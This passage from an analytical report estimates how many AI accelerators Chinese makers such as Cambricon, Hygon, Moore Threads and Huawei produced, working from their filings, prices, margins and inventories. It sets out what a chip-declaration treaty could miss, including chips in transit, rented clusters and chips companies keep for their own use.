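| 16-bit speed, from a slide attributed to a Cambricon co-founder | 345 trillion operations per second | 0.35 | 38,500 |

The draft treaty's main definition uses 16-bit speed. If the slide is right, China would have to declare about a third more computing power for the same chips than Epoch AI's database lists.

### The 4,900 units that left without a sale

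Cambricon's unit table does not balance. Opening stock plus production minus sales comes to:

*851,691 + 127,673 − 117,436 = 861,928*

Cambricon reports a closing stock of 857,057 units, which is 4,871 fewer than opening stock plus production minus sales. The opening stock is calculated from a rounded percentage, but the rounding can shift the result by only about 40 units either way. So nearly 4,900 units left inventory in 2025 without being reported as sales.

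Some of the chips may have gone into Cambricon's own computers, since it needs chips to develop and test its software. If all of them were 590s, they would have cost about 128 million yuan. The accounts show no such transfer into fixed assets and list every addition to equipment as a purchase. Cambricon could have recorded the chips as research spending instead, and 128 million yuan would be about 11 percent of its research budget.

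Scrapping 4,900 old edge chips would be much cheaper. It would cost about 1.5 million yuan before write-downs, too little to stand out in the accounts. The chips could also have been free samples, though giving away thousands of 590s would be expensive.

The best match is an entry for goods that Cambricon had shipped but not yet recorded as sold. A maker usually records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, which can be some time after they leave the warehouse. These goods had cost 130 million yuan at the end of 2025, up from 0.1 million a year earlier. At 26,300 yuan each, that is about 4,900 chips. The match could be a coincidence, especially if some of the shipments were complete servers, which cost more per chip. But if the stock column covers only what is in the warehouse, this entry accounts for the whole gap.

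A national declaration could easily omit chips in transit. Cambricon might not count them because they have left its warehouse, and the customer might not count them because it has not yet accepted them.

On Epoch AI's assumptions, Cambricon made about 152,700 data-centre chips in 2024 and 2025 and sold about 135,300. If the 4,900 were 590s on their way to customers, another 12,600 were still in the warehouse. This is similar to the estimate from the accounts, where the stock of finished goods, valued at cost, rose by 281 million yuan during 2025, enough for about 10,700 chips. A complete declaration at the end of 2025 would therefore have included about 15,000 to 17,500 Cambricon chips that did not yet appear in any sales figure.

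### Extending the count to 2026

Without a unit table for 2026, an analyst must again divide revenue by a price to estimate the number of chips. Cambricon's unaudited *Third Quarter Report 2026* (2026) gives revenue of 9,526 million yuan for the first nine months, about twice the figure a year earlier. Nearly all of this revenue should count in the calculation, because the cloud line provided 99.98 percent of revenue in the first half of the year, according to FintecDaily's *Cambricon Is Betting on Capacity* (2026).

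| Assumed price per chip | Chips sold, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 46,600 yuan (2024 average) | 204,000 |
| 58,800 yuan (2025 average) | 162,000 |
| 70,000 yuan | 136,000 |
| 80,000 yuan (top of the 2025 market range) | 119,000 |

A return to the 2024 price seems unlikely when demand is this strong. The evidence for a higher price than in 2025 is mixed. *Cambricon Bets the House on 2027* (2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Shudushe, mentions a Reuters report that Cambricon had raised its asking price for the 690, the successor to the 590, by 20 to 30 percent within two months. Cambricon replied that it had not announced any price increase. Even if the report is right, asking prices for a new chip are weak evidence of what customers paid for the chips delivered by September.

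Gross margins are a better clue to chip prices. FintecDaily gives 55.25 percent for the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2025, while Shudushe gives 59 percent for the third quarter. If a chip cost the same to make in both periods, its price rose by about 9 percent, and third-quarter sales would be about 55,000 chips instead of 60,000.

Dividing the total cost of the goods Cambricon sold by the cost per chip gives another estimate. The two margins imply that the goods sold in the nine months cost Cambricon about 4.1 billion yuan. At the 2025 cost of 26,300 yuan per chip, that is 157,000 chips, close to the estimate from the 2025 price. If the cost per chip rose by another 30 percent, as it seems to have done the year before, the count falls to about 121,000.

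Both methods give between 120,000 and 160,000 chips, and the filings cannot narrow this range much until Cambricon publishes its next unit table, due by the end of April 2027. Epoch AI expected large-scale production of the 690 to begin in the second half of 2026. If the 690 costs more and is faster, a shift towards it would mean fewer chips for the same revenue, but their total computing power might stay the same or rise. Converting the whole count at the 590's rate of 0.26 would then underestimate that computing power.

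### Inventory that is not yet chips

Cambricon's inventory has grown even faster than its sales. It reached 11,665 million yuan at the end of September 2026, up from 4,944 million at the start of the year. At the 2025 cost of a finished 590, that sum would pay for about 443,000 chips, nearly three times the higher estimate of how many it sold in those nine months.

Most of this inventory cannot run an AI model, as the breakdown for earlier dates makes clear. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Cambricon's annual report and the mid-2026 figures from Shudushe. All are after write-downs:

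| Million yuan | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 349 | 2,966 | 5,278 |
| Materials out for processing | 1,389 | 1,494 | 2,418 |
| Finished goods | 36 | 353 | 85 |
| Shipped, not yet recorded as sold | 0.1 | 130 | 465 |
| Total | 1,774 | 4,944 | 8,248 |

Raw materials and materials out for processing made up 93 percent of the total in June 2026. For a fabless company, raw materials can include wafers, separate dies and memory. Materials out for processing are held by outside contractors, such as packaging plants. Some dies will fail in packaging or testing, and others may lack memory. A company with 100,000 dies and enough memory for 60,000 chips can finish only 60,000, however much it spent on the dies.

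Finished goods and shipments were worth 550 million yuan in June, or about 21,000 chips at the 2025 cost. About 17,700 of these had already left the warehouse. Only the roughly 21,000 chips would belong in a June declaration of accelerators. The true number is probably lower, because some of the shipments may have been servers and the finished goods still include the remaining value of the old edge chips.

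Only the total inventory is available for the end of September. Shudushe reports that investors repeatedly asked Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, how much of it was raw materials, unfinished products and finished chips, and that he did not give a breakdown. The annual report will contain a breakdown, but for the end of December.

Cambricon's advance payments to suppliers, for goods or services it has not yet received, rose from 745 million yuan at the start of the year to 3,044 million by the end of September. None of this money represents chips in the company's hands. At the end of 2025, 94 percent of the advance payments had gone to a single supplier. Phoenix Finance (2026), in *Earned 3.7 Billion Yuan, Took In Only 200 Million in Cash*, cites a broker's view that Cambricon is paying early to reserve production capacity while memory is scarce.

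Customers, by contrast, pay Cambricon very little in advance. These payments, recorded as contract liabilities, fell from 188 million yuan in June to 141 million in September, according to the China Securities Journal's *Domestic AI Chip Leader's Inventory Tops 10 Billion Yuan* (2026). At the 2025 price, 141 million yuan would pay in full for only about 2,400 chips. Cambricon may well have much larger orders, since a customer can order without paying a deposit. But with advance payments this low, the accounts don't prove that anyone has already bought the chips Cambricon plans to make from its stockpile.

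A rise in Cambricon's inventory has preceded a jump in sales before. Xie (2024), an analyst at the Chinese broker Huatai, noted that the company's inventory had grown by 780 million yuan in the third quarter of 2024, to 1,015 million, and took this as a sign of coming growth. Revenue in the first quarter of 2025 then nearly matched revenue for all of 2024. In that case the materials took about two quarters to show up as sales.

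The 2026 stockpile will probably take longer to use up. In the third quarter, Cambricon sold goods that had cost it about 1.4 billion yuan. At that rate, the September inventory would last two years. Cambricon may be preparing for much higher sales in 2027, or it may have plenty of some parts and too few of others.

Cambricon reported inventory write-downs of 502 million yuan in its *Announcement on Asset Impairment Provisions for the First Three Quarters of 2026* (2026), mainly because raw materials from an earlier "strategic" stockpile had aged. A write-down lowers the materials' value in the accounts, but Cambricon still has them and could still turn old dies into working accelerators. An inspector who wanted to know how many more chips it could make would therefore have to count the physical dies and memory.

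## Hygon and the newer listed chip makers

Analysts can count Cambricon's chips because nearly all its revenue comes from accelerators and it publishes unit numbers. Hygon doesn't publish unit numbers, and its revenue is split between two kinds of chip, which it sells mostly to server makers. Its CPUs run a server's ordinary software, and its DCUs are GPU-like accelerators used for AI and scientific computing. Hygon's 2025 revenue was more than twice Cambricon's, so even if DCUs were a modest share of it, Hygon could have sold a lot of accelerators.

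| Period | Revenue, million yuan | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9,162 | 52% |
| 2025 | 14,377 | 57% |
| January to March 2026 | 4,034 | 68% |
| January to June 2026 | 9,100 | 67% |
| January to September 2026 | 14,955 | 58% |

The annual revenue comes from Hygon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The three 2026 figures come from a broker's note, *Hygon Information (688041)* (2026), the financial news outlet Caixin Global and the China Securities Journal. By the end of September 2026, Hygon's revenue for the year had exceeded its total for 2025.

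Hygon does not split this revenue between CPUs and DCUs. For 2025, it reports 14,362 million yuan under a single product heading, "high-end processors". For 2024, Yicai's *Haiguang Information (688041)* (2025), which uses the Chinese form of Hygon's name, gives 9,134 million yuan for processors and 28 million for technical services. Hygon's 2025 table of research projects does list DCUs separately, showing 714 million yuan spent on new DCU technology out of 4,086 million in total. But research spending pays for future chips, so it is a poor guide to how many DCUs Hygon sold that year.

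Cambricon's annual report gives the number of units made, sold and left in stock, but Hygon gives only the number of processors sold as a percentage of the number made. That figure was 98.84 percent in 2025, up 23.49 points, which implies 75.35 percent in 2024. A count of Hygon's 2024 sales would therefore have missed about a quarter of that year's production. The percentage doesn't show how many chips Hygon made or sold, and it combines CPUs and DCUs. For example, if Hygon made 1 million CPUs and 100,000 DCUs in 2025, about 12,800 chips would have gone unsold. They could all have been CPUs, about 1 percent of those made, or all DCUs, about 13 percent.

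Hygon says it plans production about six months ahead and stocks up on wafers and other materials. Its inventory was worth 6.4 billion yuan at the end of 2025 and 8.9 billion by September 2026, according to Ge (2026) in *Chart of the Day*. Since Hygon had sold nearly everything it finished in 2025, much of this inventory is probably material for chips it hadn't finished, as at Cambricon. Over the same nine months, customers' advance payments fell from 2 billion yuan to 12 million. About 2 billion of the 15 billion yuan in revenue may therefore have come from orders customers had already paid for in 2025.

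Hygon, like Cambricon, says it used the disclosure exemption in its 2025 report but does not identify what it withheld. The withheld information may well include the missing unit numbers.

### One total and two unknowns

Hygon's revenue is the sum of two products:

*revenue = CPUs sold × CPU price + DCUs sold × DCU price*

Hygon publishes only the left side. To get the number of DCUs, an analyst has to rearrange this as:

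*DCUs sold = revenue × DCU share of revenue ÷ DCU price*

Without a unit table, an analyst has to guess only the price of Cambricon's chips, but for Hygon must also guess the share of revenue that comes from accelerators. Errors in the two guesses can offset each other, since doubling both the price and the share leaves the estimated chip count unchanged.

The evidence on price is old. Wang (2022), an analyst at the broker Southwest Securities, expected DCUs to sell for more than 20,000 yuan once the second generation reached volume production, and prices to keep rising with each generation. The third generation, Shensuan 3, entered commercial use in 2025, according to Hygon's *Annual Assessment of the 2025 Action Plan* (2026). The average price since then therefore covers at least two generations.

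Cambricon's price offers another rough guide to the price of Hygon's accelerator, the DCU. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up China's chips from every source, rates a DCU at about 0.17 H100-equivalents. Cambricon took in 58,800 yuan for each Siyuan 590, which is rated at 0.26. At the same price per unit of computing speed, a DCU would cost about 37,500 yuan.

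Hygon's revenue for 2023 to 2025 came to 29,551 million yuan. The table shows how many DCUs that could represent:

| DCU share of revenue | At 20,000 yuan each | At 40,000 yuan each | At 60,000 yuan each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 148,000 | 74,000 | 49,000 |
| 20% | 296,000 | 148,000 | 99,000 |
| 30% | 443,000 | 222,000 | 148,000 |
| 40% | 591,000 | 296,000 | 197,000 |

The highest count is twelve times the lowest. The two largest counts are hard to believe, because a high DCU share would probably have come from newer and more expensive chips. Excluding them still leaves a range of about 50,000 to 300,000.

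ChinaTalk estimates that Hygon had sold 160,000 accelerators by early 2026. That count is consistent with DCUs making up 11 percent of Hygon's revenue at 20,000 yuan per chip, 22 percent at 40,000 or 33 percent at 60,000. This doesn't support the estimate, because other plausible combinations of share and price would give half or twice as many chips. Hygon's annual report gives neither DCU revenue nor units sold, so any count derived from it needs an assumption from elsewhere. ChinaTalk nevertheless considers its counts for Chinese makers fairly reliable because they "can be derived directly from company reports".

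The table leaves out earlier sales. Hygon's *Listing Announcement* (2022) attributes the company's first annual profit, in 2021, partly to volume sales of DCUs, but total revenue that year was only 2.3 billion yuan. Sales since the end of 2025 matter more. If Hygon sold 160,000 DCUs from 2023 to 2025, and the DCU share and price have not changed, it sold about 81,000 more in the first nine months of 2026.

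### Clues from margins and costs

Some analysts look to the gross margin for a second equation. The broker's note *Hygon Information (688041)* reports that the margin fell 5.6 percentage points to 55.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and attributes this to a larger share of DCUs, which have lower margins than CPUs. If so, the overall margin is an average of the CPU and DCU margins, weighted by each product's share of revenue. But Hygon publishes neither product's margin, so this equation adds two unknowns.

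The annual margin fell from 63.7 percent in 2024 to 57.8 percent in 2025. Different guesses about the two products lead to very different DCU shares:

| Assumed CPU margin | Assumed DCU margin | DCU share, 2024 | DCU share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 4% | 24% |
| 65% | 45% | 7% | 36% |
| 70% | 45% | 25% | 49% |

The DCU share rises steeply in all three versions only because they assume that each product's margin stayed the same. Hygon attributes the fall in margin to higher prices for materials and memory, and to a shortage of packaging capacity. If these factors explain the whole fall, the DCU share may not have risen at all.

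Hygon's cost breakdown also hints at a shift towards DCUs. Spending on direct materials rose by 126 percent in 2025, while spending on packaging and testing rose by 45 percent and revenue by 57 percent. A shift towards DCUs would produce this pattern because they contain high-bandwidth memory, an expensive material that CPUs mostly do without, but a jump in memory prices would produce it too. The broker's guess is probably right about the direction, given how fast demand for accelerators has grown, but it doesn't include a figure for the DCU share.

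If Hygon published its DCU revenue separately, the table of counts would shrink to a single row, in which the highest count is three times the lowest. The estimate would still be wide, but about as precise as a revenue-based estimate for any other maker whose price is uncertain.

In 2025 Hygon planned to absorb Sugon, a server maker, through a share swap, but it dropped the plan in December. The merger would have led Hygon to publish even less about its chip sales, because the merged company's revenue would have included whole servers and left out the chips Hygon sold to Sugon.

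### The five newer makers

Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame have all gone public or applied to do so since 2025. All five design accelerators, and the Chinese press sometimes calls four of them (all but Iluvatar CoreX) the "four little dragons" of graphics processors. ChinaTalk gives a count for each:

| Maker | Chips shipped | Counted up to | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
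|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enflame | 80,000 | about mid-2025 | 0.19 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 30 June 2025 | 0.18 | 9,600 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | about mid-2025 | 0.15 | 3,750 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | not stated | 0.24 | 6,075 |
| Biren | 12,000 | not stated | 0.19 | 2,304 |
| All five | 195,000 | | 0.19 | 36,700 |

Together the five makers account for about 4 percent of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese chip makers. Even if their true counts were twice as high, the domestic total would rise by only about 4 percent. Hygon alone adds more uncertainty than that, because the DCU counts above convert to anywhere from about 8,000 to 98,000 H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's rating.

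The missing dates for MetaX and Biren matter because both companies are growing so fast. MetaX expects revenue of 2,541 to 3,106 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026, which it says is 106 to 151 percent more than a year earlier. That implies 1,236 million yuan for the same months of 2025. Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026) gives 562 million yuan for the first quarter of 2026, up 75 percent, so MetaX earned about 320 million in the first quarter of 2025 and the other 916 million in the following six months. If ChinaTalk's count for MetaX stops in March 2025 rather than June, it could miss several thousand chips.

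### Checking Moore Threads' 25,000 chips

Moore Threads has published enough revenue figures to check whether 25,000 chips is plausible. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue of 1,506 million yuan, up 243 percent, which puts 2024 at 438 million. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) gives 1,736 million yuan for the first half of 2026, and that growth rate implies about 702 million for the first half of 2025.

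Earlier revenue was much smaller. Moore Threads' prospectus (2025) reports average growth of more than 200 percent a year over the company's last three full years, so revenue was less than 49 million yuan in 2022 and, if growth was steady, around 146 million in 2023. Total revenue up to June 2025 was about 1.3 billion yuan, or roughly 53,000 yuan for each of the 25,000 chips.

That is nearly as much as Cambricon received for a Siyuan 590, although ChinaTalk rates the Moore Threads chip at little more than half the speed. Moore Threads would therefore have charged over 50 percent more than Cambricon per unit of speed. Its customers may have paid extra for other features, such as graphics, or the chip count may be too low. At Cambricon's price per unit of speed, the same revenue would represent about 39,000 chips.

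A third possibility is that much of the revenue did not come from accelerators. This is probably at least part of the answer, since Moore Threads also sells graphics cards and complete clusters. The revenue supports a count in the tens of thousands, but we can't use it to tell whether the count is 25,000 or 39,000.

Even if ChinaTalk's count of 25,000 chips was exactly right in June 2025, it was badly out of date a year later. Moore Threads took in about 804 million yuan in the second half of 2025 and another 1,736 million in the first half of 2026, together nearly twice its revenue from 2022 to June 2025. At 53,000 yuan per chip, that is another 48,000 chips. Global Times reports large-scale sales of the company's flagship accelerator, the MTT S5000. If newer chips like this brought in twice as much each, the number of additional chips would be 24,000. The total by mid-2026 was therefore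 probably between 49,000 and 73,000, two to three times ChinaTalk's count.

Enflame's count is also out of date, because it stops in June 2025. The company expected revenue in the first half of 2026 to grow by 259 to 289 percent from a year earlier, to about the same as its revenue for all of 2025. This implies that the first half of 2025 contributed only 26 to 28 percent of that year's revenue. The count therefore misses nearly three quarters of Enflame's 2025 sales by value.

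Biren reported in March 2026 that its 2025 revenue was about three times that of 2024. Its count of 12,000 chips has no cut-off date, so it is unclear how much of this growth the count includes. If the count ends in mid-2025, like the others, Biren had probably shipped well over 12,000 chips by the time ChinaTalk published.

### Why a prospectus often has more detail

Much of the difference in disclosure comes from the exchange's questions, because the exchange can hold up an application until it is satisfied with the answers. Hygon's production table shows how little a listed company can disclose in the annual report form.

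Moore Threads filed its first prospectus on 30 June 2025 (Dou, 2025, *Moore Threads to Raise USD1.1 Billion in Shanghai IPO to Fund AI*). The exchange sent its questions on 17 July. The company, its sponsoring bank, its lawyers and its auditor worked on the reply, according to *Response from Moore Threads and intermediary agencies to the first round* (2025). The audited accounts for the listing (2025) cover three full years and the six months to 30 June 2025, so readers can follow the company's growth under consistent definitions.

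In one of its answers, Moore Threads stated that a relatively high proportion of the customers for its graphics products, including the S3000 and S50, bought more. A customer with many unused cards has little reason to order again, so repeat orders make it more likely that the sales were real and the cards went into use. Repeat orders from a distributor are weaker evidence, because it may be stocking up for other reasons.

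The exchange questioned Hygon about its customers before the company listed in 2022. Hygon's reply to the second round of questions (2022) spends 32 pages on important customers and related-party sales. The 2025 annual report covers customers in a table of five unnamed buyers and a short explanation. The fullest public account of Hygon's customers may therefore date from before the AI boom.

Hygon also seems to have disclosed less about individual products over time. About a month after Hygon listed, Wang could forecast separate prices for its DCUs and its most powerful CPUs. By 2026, a broker was trying to infer the DCU share from changes in the gross margin, which suggests that Hygon did not publish sales for each product.

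Prospectuses have their own weaknesses. Moore Threads wrote its prospectus to sell 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan each, or 8 billion yuan in total, so it had more reason than in an ordinary year to present its sales favourably. The review also left little time for repeated rounds of questions. It took 122 days from acceptance to registration, according to a newspaper article, *Valued at 53.7 Billion Yuan, What Is Holding Moore Threads Up?* (2025).

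The prospectus figures are also out of date by the time the shares start trading. Moore Threads listed on 5 December 2025, more than five months after the last day covered by its audited accounts, and it earned over half of its 2025 revenue in the second half of the year. Its next annual reports should be more current but may be less detailed. Moore Threads also aims to list in Hong Kong within a year, according to Caixin Global. The prospectus for that listing could be both current and detailed.

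For Biren, which listed in Hong Kong, where annual reports need no unit table, the prospectus may remain the best source for longer.

### Graphics cards in the unit count

Moore Threads designs what it calls full-function GPUs, which handle both AI and graphics. Chen and Li (2025), analysts at the broker Huaan Securities, describe products for markets ranging from government and corporate data centres to consumer devices. AI computing products bring in most of the revenue, but the cheaper graphics cards can still make up most of the units sold.

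Take a maker with revenue of 1 billion yuan, 90 percent of it from accelerators at 50,000 yuan each and 10 percent from consumer graphics cards at 2,000 yuan:

| | Revenue, million yuan | Price, yuan | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 900 | 50,000 | 18,000 |
| Graphics cards | 100 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14,700 (average) | 68,000 |

Counting all 68,000 units as accelerators would give nearly four times the true number. Dividing all the revenue by the accelerator price would give 20,000, which is 11 percent too high. For a company like this, revenue is the safer starting point unless the unit table separates the products. Cambricon's edge chips cause the same problem, but Cambricon reports their revenue separately.

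Graphics cards installed in servers, for example to run virtual desktops for office workers, are harder to classify. They are in data centres, and some can run AI models reasonably well, but the maker may have designed and sold them for graphics. Whether they belong in a declaration depends on how an agreement defines an accelerator, and honest officials using different definitions could easily reach different totals from the same sales ledger. Many of these cards could count under a definition based on speed or memory, which the draft treaty uses for clusters, but most would not under one based on what the maker built them for.

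### Clusters in the revenue

Selling complete clusters has the opposite effect, inflating revenue without adding chips. Global Times reports that Moore Threads attributed its growth in the first half of 2026 partly to its Kuae clusters. According to Caixin Global, Cambricon and Hygon are also moving from single chips towards complete systems with customised software.

The error is largest while a company is changing what it sells. Suppose a cluster brings in 60 percent more per chip than a bare card. If a maker went from selling a fifth of its chips in clusters to selling four fifths that way, its revenue per chip would rise by 32 percent, even if it charged no more for the chip itself. An analyst who divided this year's revenue by last year's revenue per chip would then overstate the number of chips sold by 32 percent.

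Gross margins give some idea of how far Moore Threads has shifted towards selling clusters. Its gross profit was 989 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or 57 percent of revenue, compared with about 485 million, or 69 percent, a year earlier. A maker usually earns a lower margin on equipment it buys and resells than on its own chips, so selling more clusters would lower its overall margin. If the company's chips still earned 69 percent and it resold the additional equipment at cost, that equipment made up about 18 percent of revenue. Excluding it would lower an estimate of chips sold in those six months by the same percentage. But higher memory prices could also explain part of the fall in margin, as they may have at Hygon.

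Biren's gross margin hardly changed in 2025, as its revenue grew by 207 percent and its gross profit by 211 percent. Either its mix of chips and other equipment stayed much the same, or changes in prices and costs offset a shift in the mix.

Clusters can also cause an undercount. If a maker keeps a cluster and rents out time on it, the cluster counts as the maker's own equipment in its accounts. The chips are then missing from the sales column of the unit table, even though they are running in a data centre. Clusters that a maker sells can also be missing from its sales at first, because a customer may take months to accept a whole system after the chips arrive.

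## Chips made inside Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu

A small chip maker may keep the odd cluster and rent it out. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu do this routinely, because each of them runs a large cloud business as well as a chip business. None of the three publishes how many accelerators it makes, yet by ChinaTalk's count they have made most of China's:

| Maker | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
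|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 201,800 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 0.13 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon, Hygon and the five newer makers | 525,000 | 0.20 | 107,300 |

The three companies account for 88 percent of the computing power in this table, and Huawei alone accounts for 77 percent. A 20 percent error in the Huawei figure would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents, more than Cambricon, Hygon and the five newer makers have produced combined.

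### What Huawei publishes

Huawei's employees own the company through a union committee, so it does not have to meet a stock exchange's disclosure rules for listed companies. KPMG audited its full 2025 accounts and gave them a clean opinion, but Huawei's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains only a summary, which KPMG warns omits some of the disclosures that international accounting standards require. Huawei also issues accounts during the year for investors in its Chinese bonds, but those investors mainly need group totals such as revenue, profit and debt.

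The annual report divides revenue between six businesses. The first column of figures comes from Huawei's *2024 Annual Report*, and the other two from the 2025 report:

| Revenue, million yuan | 2024, as first published | 2024, restated | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT infrastructure | 369,903 | 365,424 | 375,014 |
| Consumer devices | 339,006 | 339,006 | 344,473 |
| Cloud computing | 38,523 | 33,325 | 32,161 |
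| Digital power | 68,678 | 68,607 | 77,312 |
| Car technology | 26,353 | 26,158 | 45,018 |
| Other | 19,609 | 29,552 | 6,963 |
| Total | 862,072 | 862,072 | 880,941 |

Sales of Ascend chips and servers belong under ICT infrastructure, where Huawei describes its computing business. That revenue line also covers mobile base stations, fibre-optic networks, data storage, maintenance services and Kunpeng, Huawei's general-purpose processors. If a customer rents Ascend chips through Huawei Cloud, the revenue goes under cloud computing instead.

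Huawei does not report Ascend on a separate line, and it describes the growth of its computing business only in words. It reported "rapid growth" in 2025, and the press release from Huawei (2026) adds that the business "continued to seize opportunities in AI". The annual report says Ascend has 4 million developers, more than 3,000 partner companies and 43 large AI models trained on the chips, but it does not give a number of chips. Huawei does report shipments of car components, which exceeded 38 million in 2025.

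In its restated 2024 figures, Huawei moved 9.9 billion yuan of revenue into "other", about half of it from cloud computing. A reader who compares the two reports as first published would think that cloud revenue fell by 16.5 percent in 2025, when the like-for-like fall was 3.5 percent.

### How many chips the totals would allow

The revenue of Huawei's ICT infrastructure business limits how many Ascends it can have sold, but the limit is too loose to rule out any estimate. If all of the segment's 2025 revenue had come from chips sold at about $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT in its study of Huawei's chips, Huawei would have sold 2.7 million of them. At the 58,800 yuan that Cambricon received for a Siyuan 590, the limit is 6.4 million. The highest estimate of Huawei's actual 2025 output is about 800,000. The limit also doesn't cover chips that Huawei kept.

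The segment's growth doesn't help much either. Revenue rose by 9.6 billion yuan, or 2.6 percent, one of the "muted gains" in Yicai's *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*. AI chip revenue probably grew much faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, the chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025. That is about 52 billion yuan, or 14 percent of the segment's revenue.

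If AI chip revenue grew by 59 percent in 2025, in line with one estimate of unit growth, it would have risen by about 19 billion yuan and the rest of the segment would have shrunk by 3 percent. That is plausible, since Huawei says its network business was coping with a weak investment cycle. But it is about as plausible that AI chip revenue doubled and the rest shrank by 5 percent.

Huawei's balance sheet doesn't list AI chips separately either. Its inventory, which includes some contract costs, grew by 16 billion yuan in 2025 to 195 billion. Some of this is probably Ascend chips and parts, but the total also covers phones, base stations and everything else Huawei makes. At Cambricon's cost of 26,300 yuan per chip, 1 percent of the total would pay for 74,000 accelerators.

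### Chips that never become sales

Under Huawei's accounting policies, the group accounts exclude sales between subsidiaries. If Huawei builds equipment for its own use, it records the equipment as an asset, valued at the cost of materials and labour plus a share of factory costs. It then writes off electronic equipment over two to five years. An Ascend chip in a Huawei data centre is therefore part of "property, plant and equipment", a 190 billion yuan line that also includes buildings, vehicles and factory machines. After five years, the chip's book value may be close to zero even if it still works.

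Chips in a cloud business do earn revenue, but this revenue can't be converted into a count in the usual way. Take a company that makes 100 chips, sells 60 of them for 60,000 yuan each, and rents out the other 40 for 20,000 yuan a year each:

| | Revenue in the first year, yuan | Chips implied at 60,000 yuan each | Actual chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 3,600,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Rented out | 800,000 | 13 | 40 |

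An analyst who counts only sales misses the 40 rented chips. If the analyst also adds the rent and divides by the price of a chip, the estimate includes 13 of them in the first year and misses 27. It then adds another 13 in each of the next two years, although the company has installed no new chips. By the fourth year, the estimate exceeds the 40 rented chips that exist.

Outsiders may not be able to see even the rental income from these chips. Huawei Cloud took in 72.1 billion yuan in 2025 including sales to other parts of Huawei, but only 32.2 billion from outside customers, so 55 percent of its revenue came from within Huawei. Much of that internal revenue was probably for ordinary storage and computing, but any Ascend chips that Huawei uses to train its own models or run its phone assistant would produce neither sales nor rent from outside customers.

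A sales-based estimate of China's stock therefore has to count separately the chips that companies make for their own use. When the columns in Cambricon's unit table don't balance, the gap may include such chips, but Huawei doesn't publish a unit table.

### What Huawei's executives have said

The best official indication of volume is still Eric Xu's figure of more than 300 SuperPoDs, which would contain roughly 115,000 Ascend 910Cs if each had its full 384 chips. This is close to a minimum for Huawei's output up to September 2025, since the company also sells Ascends in smaller servers. In its 2025 annual report, Huawei says that customers in several industries use SuperPoDs at scale, but doesn't give the number.

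Statements like Xu's will get harder to convert into chip counts. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes the newer Atlas 850, which has eight chips per server and can link 128 servers into one SuperPoD of 1,024 chips. A future announcement of 100 SuperPoDs could mean 38,400 chips at 384 per SuperPoD or 102,400 at 1,024, and fewer if customers buy smaller configurations.

Huawei also publishes a roadmap of future chips, which helps convert chip counts to H100-equivalents but doesn't show how many chips the company will make. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the two generations after the Ascend 950, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. 100,000 Ascend 950s would equal about 50,000 H100s. If Huawei meets its plan, the same number of 970s would equal about 200,000, so a record of its sales that didn't name the model would be of little use by then.

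### Outside estimates for 2024 and 2025

Huawei discloses so little that most counts come from analysts who study its suppliers. Published estimates of Ascend 910B output in 2024 range from 200,000 to about 450,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the 2024 total for all types of Ascend at 507,000, most of them 910Bs.

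The range of estimates for 2025 is wider. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 Ascends, the broker Bernstein at close to 700,000, and Patel and colleagues at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. By ChinaTalk's ratings, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is at least 400,000 H100-equivalents, or almost four times the total that Cambricon, Hygon and the five newer makers have shipped.

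The counts that support the high figure are not independent, and much of their agreement may come from one firm's model of the supply chain. Epoch AI also has 800,000 for 2025, and ChinaTalk's total for the two years is only 5 percent below the one from SemiAnalysis. However, Epoch AI explains in its methodology that it combines volume estimates from outside analysts, and ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's count of 650,000 Ascend 910Cs is almost exactly the 653,000 in the SemiAnalysis study.

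The figures differ partly because they count different chips. The SemiAnalysis figure includes chips with dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, in breach of US export controls. If the Commerce Department counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, the 605,000 chips it left out would have needed at most 1.2 million foreign dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million, so both figures could be right.

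Patel and colleagues would not accept this explanation. They consider a reported figure of 200,000 far too low, and expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and nearly 500,000 910Bs. The two sides therefore also disagree about Chinese production, so a difference in definitions can account for only part of the gap.

The unit matters as well. A 910C has two logic dies and a 910B has one, and Patel and colleagues think Huawei had more dies than it had memory to go with them. Their estimates for 2025 therefore support four quite different numbers:

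| What someone might call Huawei's 2025 output | Number |
|---|---|
| Finished chips | 805,000 |
| Dies inside those finished chips | 1.46 million |
| Chips that SMIC's dies would allow with unlimited memory | about 1.5 million |
| Dies made by SMIC | about 2.5 million |

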